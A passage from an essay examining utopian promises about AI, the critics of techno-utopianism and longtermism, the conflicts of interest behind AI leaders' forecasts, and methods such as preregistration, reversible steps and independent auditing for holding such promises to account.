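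Berlin adds that a perfect society is impossible even in theory, because real goods conflict. A society that gives strong people complete liberty will leave weak people with little, and a judge can't always be both merciful and just. Great wealth might ease some of these conflicts by letting people with different ideals live in separate communities, as the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). But someone would still have to decide whether a community may stop its children from leaving.

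Part of Popper's criticism does not apply to Muehlhauser, because he offers no blueprint and expects the real outcome to be quite unlike his sketch. But in one way a good that nobody can imagine is worse than a blueprint, because it gives opponents no details to examine. A reader who dislikes *Walden Two* can at least object to its code of conduct.

Popper's preference for fighting concrete evils doesn't rule out most of Muehlhauser's list, since disease, pain and poverty are all concrete. It also doesn't guarantee decent methods. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and ending it was clearly a concrete aim, but in the last years of the campaign in South Asia, vaccinators sometimes broke into people's homes and vaccinated them by force.

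Berlin was writing about people who are certain of paradise. Someone who gives it one chance in a thousand can still weigh it against the harm of pursuing it. But if its value has no limit, being unsure doesn't protect them from the problem of fanaticism, in which even a tiny probability of paradise can outweigh any harm.

At least one powerful person has accepted reasoning of this kind. In 2022 Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the new Earth was separate, and he defended playing repeatedly. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any Earth is left is about 0.12%. Bankman-Fried was also a major donor to projects meant to protect the long-term future. In 2023 a jury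 convicted him of defrauding his customers of billions of dollars. Many people commit fraud without any such philosophy, so the conviction doesn't show that philosophy led him to it.

### The critics of techno-utopianism and the replies

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised similar worries about the study of existential risk, their own field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they call its most influential approach "techno-utopian". This approach combines transhumanism with the moral views that the value of the world is the total well-being in it and that effects on the far future matter most.

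Cremer and Kemp object that this approach builds a disputed ideal into the definition of the danger. If an existential risk is anything that could permanently deprive humanity of most of its potential, then never building a technological utopia may count as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Most people want to avoid extinction, but far fewer share this ideal. Cremer and Kemp add that a small, unrepresentative group developed the approach, and that it can lead to dangerous proposals. For example, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) discusses having everyone wear a device that constantly records them, in case someone tries to build a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from what makes a future ideal, and to give the public more say in what to do about the risks.

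Bostrom had written in the same paper that he was not recommending such surveillance all things considered, and that it could make tyranny more likely. Others in the field had also set limits. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord advises people working on existential risk not to be dishonest or fanatical, and not to take irreversible steps on their own. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that naive calculations that justify doing harm for a greater good are almost never correct in practice. Karnofsky warned in an essay two months before FTX collapsed that trying to maximise anything is dangerous, because people have to be very sure they are maximising the right thing.

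These warnings are sensible and seem sincere. But a warning that causing harm rarely leads to a better outcome is weaker than a rule against causing harm, because a reader who believes the future could hold trillions of lives may still decide that her own case is an exception.

Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate the two subjects works up to a point. Governments can justify spending heavily on preventing extinction by counting only the eight billion people alive now. But anyone who asks how much people today should sacrifice for the future must also ask what that future would be worth.

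The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are harsher in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They say that dreams of utopia let companies present themselves as saving humanity while building systems that harm people now, for example by exploiting low-paid workers and concentrating power.

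James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, both sympathetic to transhumanism, answered an earlier version of this case in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They complain that the case lumps together people who disagree and ignores a long tradition of left-wing hopes for technology. The supposed allies do disagree about AI. Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. The connection to eugenics is real but is weak evidence of what people believe now. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later served as president of the British Eugenics Society, but Bostrom and most other transhumanists today oppose letting governments decide who may have children.

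Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the origins of anyone's ideas. Engineers test a bridge or a medicine against a stated purpose. A system meant to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can test it fully, and Gebru and Torres recommend building narrower, testable systems instead. AI companies can reply that they test for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, without needing a complete list of uses. But those tests catch only the dangers someone has thought of, so they are poorly suited to a technology that is promised to have effects nobody can imagine.

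### Promises from people with something to sell

Amodei explains at the start of "Machines of Loving Grace" why he had said little about the benefits of AI. He thought most of the benefits would come anyway, while work on the risks could change the outcome. He didn't want to sound like a propagandist for his own company or have the subject associated with science fiction. He also disliked hearing company leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought it dangerous to describe a practical goal in religious terms. He still wrote the essay because he thinks people need something to hope for as well as something to fear.

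Altman was less restrained in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), which announces that "the takeoff has started". Seventy-one years after Strauss's speech, he also writes that "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." He has better grounds than Strauss had, because the price of using AI at a given level of ability had been falling very quickly. But he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity, which is still metered. Even if intelligence were free, people would still have to pay for laboratories, land and building materials, just as they would still have to pay for power lines if fuel were free. Altman does add that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should control too much of the technology.

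Other heads of AI companies made large promises in 2025. Demis Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in *Personal Superintelligence*, promised everyone a superintelligence to help with their own goals.

| Who | Promise | When | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Cancer deaths down by 95% or more | Five to ten years after very capable AI arrives | A smaller fall |
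| Altman | Robots that do tasks in the real world | Possibly 2027 | No such robots, though he doesn't say how capable they must be |
| Altman | Intelligence too cheap to meter | "Well within grasp" | Not stated |
| Hassabis | Cures for all disease | Possibly within a decade or so | Any disease still without a cure |
| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence for everyone | "In sight" | Not stated |

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check, but its timeline starts only when the AI exists, so he can always say that the AI hasn't arrived yet.

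In 2019, OpenAI capped the returns of its first outside investors at a hundred times their investment, and anything beyond that was to go to its nonprofit parent. A cap that high only matters if a company might become almost unimaginably valuable. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares.

A financial interest doesn't make a claim false. Vaccine makers profit from vaccines, yet vaccines work, and the people building AI know things about it that outsiders don't. Medical research gives some idea of how much bias to allow for. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and medical device studies and found that those paid for by manufacturers were about 27% more likely to report favourable results. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence alongside manufacturers' own findings.

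The atomic case suggests that when sellers get paid affects how they treat grand promises. Electricity companies stood to profit from nuclear power, yet they played down Strauss's promise because they would soon have to explain actual bills to customers. AI companies raise money from investors years before anyone can check their boldest forecasts, so they can profit from a promise before they keep it. They can also profit from a warning, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful.

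### The case for describing good futures

Rudolf and Florence argue in *Positive Visions for AI* that people should talk more about what they hope AI will do. They think these hopes have shrunk because people who expect extinction concentrate on avoiding it, people in policy fear sounding like science fiction, and companies focus on products. They worry that this could make a bad outcome more likely. Altman has said that he became interested in AI partly through Yudkowsky, who had meant to warn people about it. AI systems also learn from what people write about AI, so repeated stories of machines turning on their makers may be bad training data.

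Most of Rudolf and Florence's own hopes for AI are specific. They hope it will do people's taxes, match them with suitable jobs and help hostile countries compromise without first fighting to see who would win. Specific hopes are useful because other people can correct them. For example, Rudolf and Florence say that one-to-one tutoring raises results by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above 98% of the others, and that AI tutors might match it. The figure comes from small studies that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom described in 1984. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) reviewed 96 randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, which is still well worth having but would lift the same pupil above only about 64%.

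Rudolf and Florence take the risk of extinction seriously and admit that politics could spoil a rich future. But they write that medicine should reach the point of curing everything "as fast as possible", which doesn't follow from how good it would be to get there.

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord offer a more careful way to be hopeful in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of the future's expected value. Its opposite, an existential eucatastrophe, is an event that greatly increases that value. They adapted the term from J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

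Suppose there is a 40% chance of a future worth 100 and a 60% chance of one worth nothing, so the expected value is 40. If researchers found a reliable way to align AI and raised the chance of the good future to 80%, the expected value would double. By this definition their discovery would be a eucatastrophe, although nobody's life had improved yet. Describing the same future in more glowing terms would not raise the expected value. The definition is useful for planning because it directs attention to events that would improve the odds.

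MacAskill proposes that society aim for "viatopia", a state from which people could reach a very good future, without deciding now what that future should be. In such a society, the risk of catastrophe would be low, no group could fix the outcome for everyone else, and people could keep arguing and changing their minds. Parents do something similar when they try to give a daughter good health, an education and some savings without knowing whether she will want to be a surgeon or a carpenter.

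Viatopia answers much of Popper's complaint, because people can change their aims without wasting everything they have done so far. It also differs from Kevin Kelly's "protopia", a society that gets slightly better every year, since a series of small improvements can still end in a trap such as a comfortable dictatorship. But viatopia favours some of the futures people want over others. Someone who wants to settle the stars immediately, or to live under one permanent religious law, would have to wait or give way, and someone would have to enforce that. Keeping options open for a long time also has drawbacks, particularly for people who will die before anyone chooses. And Popper might still object that viatopia is a distant ideal while people are suffering now.

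### Planning around an enormous promise

If hope for the benefits makes a danger look smaller, planners should estimate the risk before they discuss the benefits. Finucane's experiment with hurried students offers a little support for giving planners plenty of time. But nobody seems to have shown that changing the order removes the bias, and the replication suggests that starting with the risks could make the benefits look too small. A better method would be to have different people estimate the risks and the benefits, and to keep them apart until both estimates are finished.

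A promise should also come with a date, a price and a statement of what would count as failure. It is hard to show that "AI will transform medicine" has failed, but "deaths from pancreatic cancer will halve by 2040" can be checked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register publicly what they would measure before they began, only 2 of 25 did. Some of the earlier successes probably came from choosing a measure afterwards, though other things may have changed too. Since 2003, the British Treasury has told planners to add an allowance for optimism to their cost estimates, based on how far similar projects overran. Planners who can't give a date or price can say so, as Soddy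 did.

To guard against people using a perfect end to excuse any means, planners can rule out some methods in advance, such as fraud or seizing power, however large the promised benefits. They can also prefer steps that they can undo. Popper called this "piecemeal engineering" and contrasted it with remaking society from a blueprint, which he thought required a few people to hold power over everyone else. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued more generally in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an irreversible choice gives up the value of whatever people would have learned later. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 100 or −80, so its expected value is 10. If people first run a trial that costs 5 and reveals which it is, they can stop in the bad case, and the expected value rises to 45.

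This works only if the trial can reveal the danger and people can stop. Some steps that look small are impossible to reverse. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall the copies.

The best remedy for sellers' optimism is to let someone else check their claims. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested how to do this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. If AI companies choose and pay the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan, those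 evaluators will have the same incentive to favor their clients as Gujarat's ordinary auditors.
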